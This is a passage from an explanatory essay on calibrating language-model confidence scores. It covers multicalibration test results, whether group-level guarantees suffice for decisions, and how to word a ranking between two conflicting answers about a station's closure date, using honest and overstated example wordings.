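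Detommaso and colleagues tested an improved version with four open models. On a broad set of exam questions, it reduced the average squared error from 0.305 to 0.225. A simple rescaling that ignored the groups reached 0.228, so most of the improvement came from ordinary calibration. In another test, which measured calibration separately for 16 subjects, it improved for 15 but became slightly worse for the "miscellaneous" questions.

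To use multicalibration for the railway question, the developer should treat each conflicting pair as one case and label it by whether the preferred response was correct. The groups might include questions about dates, questions about small places, and pairs with a wide gap in P(True). The guarantee covers only the listed groups, and each group needs enough graded pairs. It also requires new prompts to resemble the graded ones, so it doesn't cover prompts designed to mislead the model.

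### Whether a group guarantee is enough

The main reply to the impossibility results is that people can make good decisions without a guarantee for each case. Barber and colleagues suggest that a patient would typically want accurate predictions for similar patients and wouldn't care about arbitrary groups of very different ones. Detommaso and colleagues go further and say that people can safely use calibrated scores as if they were true probabilities.

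Suppose an editor is compiling a guide to several hundred closed stations. A correct date earns one point, a wrong date loses one point, and a blank scores zero. Printing the preferred date averages 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14 points per station, so the editor should leave these dates blank. If the publisher insists on a date for every station, the preferred one is still better, because the other averages 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46. The editor can make both decisions well without knowing which individual dates are wrong.

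This reply is convincing for someone who makes many similar decisions. It is less satisfying for someone who needs only one date, since correct dates for other stations won't make up for an error on this one. But that person still has to decide, and the rate for the most relevant tested class is usually the best number available. They should stop relying on it if they learn something the class leaves out, such as that another village with the same name lost its station in 1962.

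### Wording the result

A justified ranking names the class, gives the chance that each response is correct, and includes the chance that both are wrong:

> "We graded 300 cases in which this model gave conflicting answers to questions about railway history. The response with the higher P(True) was correct in 43% of them, the other response was correct in 27%, and neither was correct in 30%. Based on these results, 1962 is the better candidate, but it is more likely to be wrong than right. We found no timetable or closure notice."

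An overstated ranking might use the same evidence:

> "There is a 62% chance that the station closed in 1962. The model is more confident in that date, most of its samples agree, and it chose the same date when we asked it to compare the two."

The 62% figure excludes cases where both dates are wrong. The second sentence also presents three overlapping signals from one model as if they were separate confirmations.

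If no test covers the question, the right wording withholds the ranking:

> "The model gave two dates, 1962 and 1964. At least one is wrong, and both may be. We can't say which is more reliable, because we found no outside record and know of no test of this model's confidence scores on questions like this."
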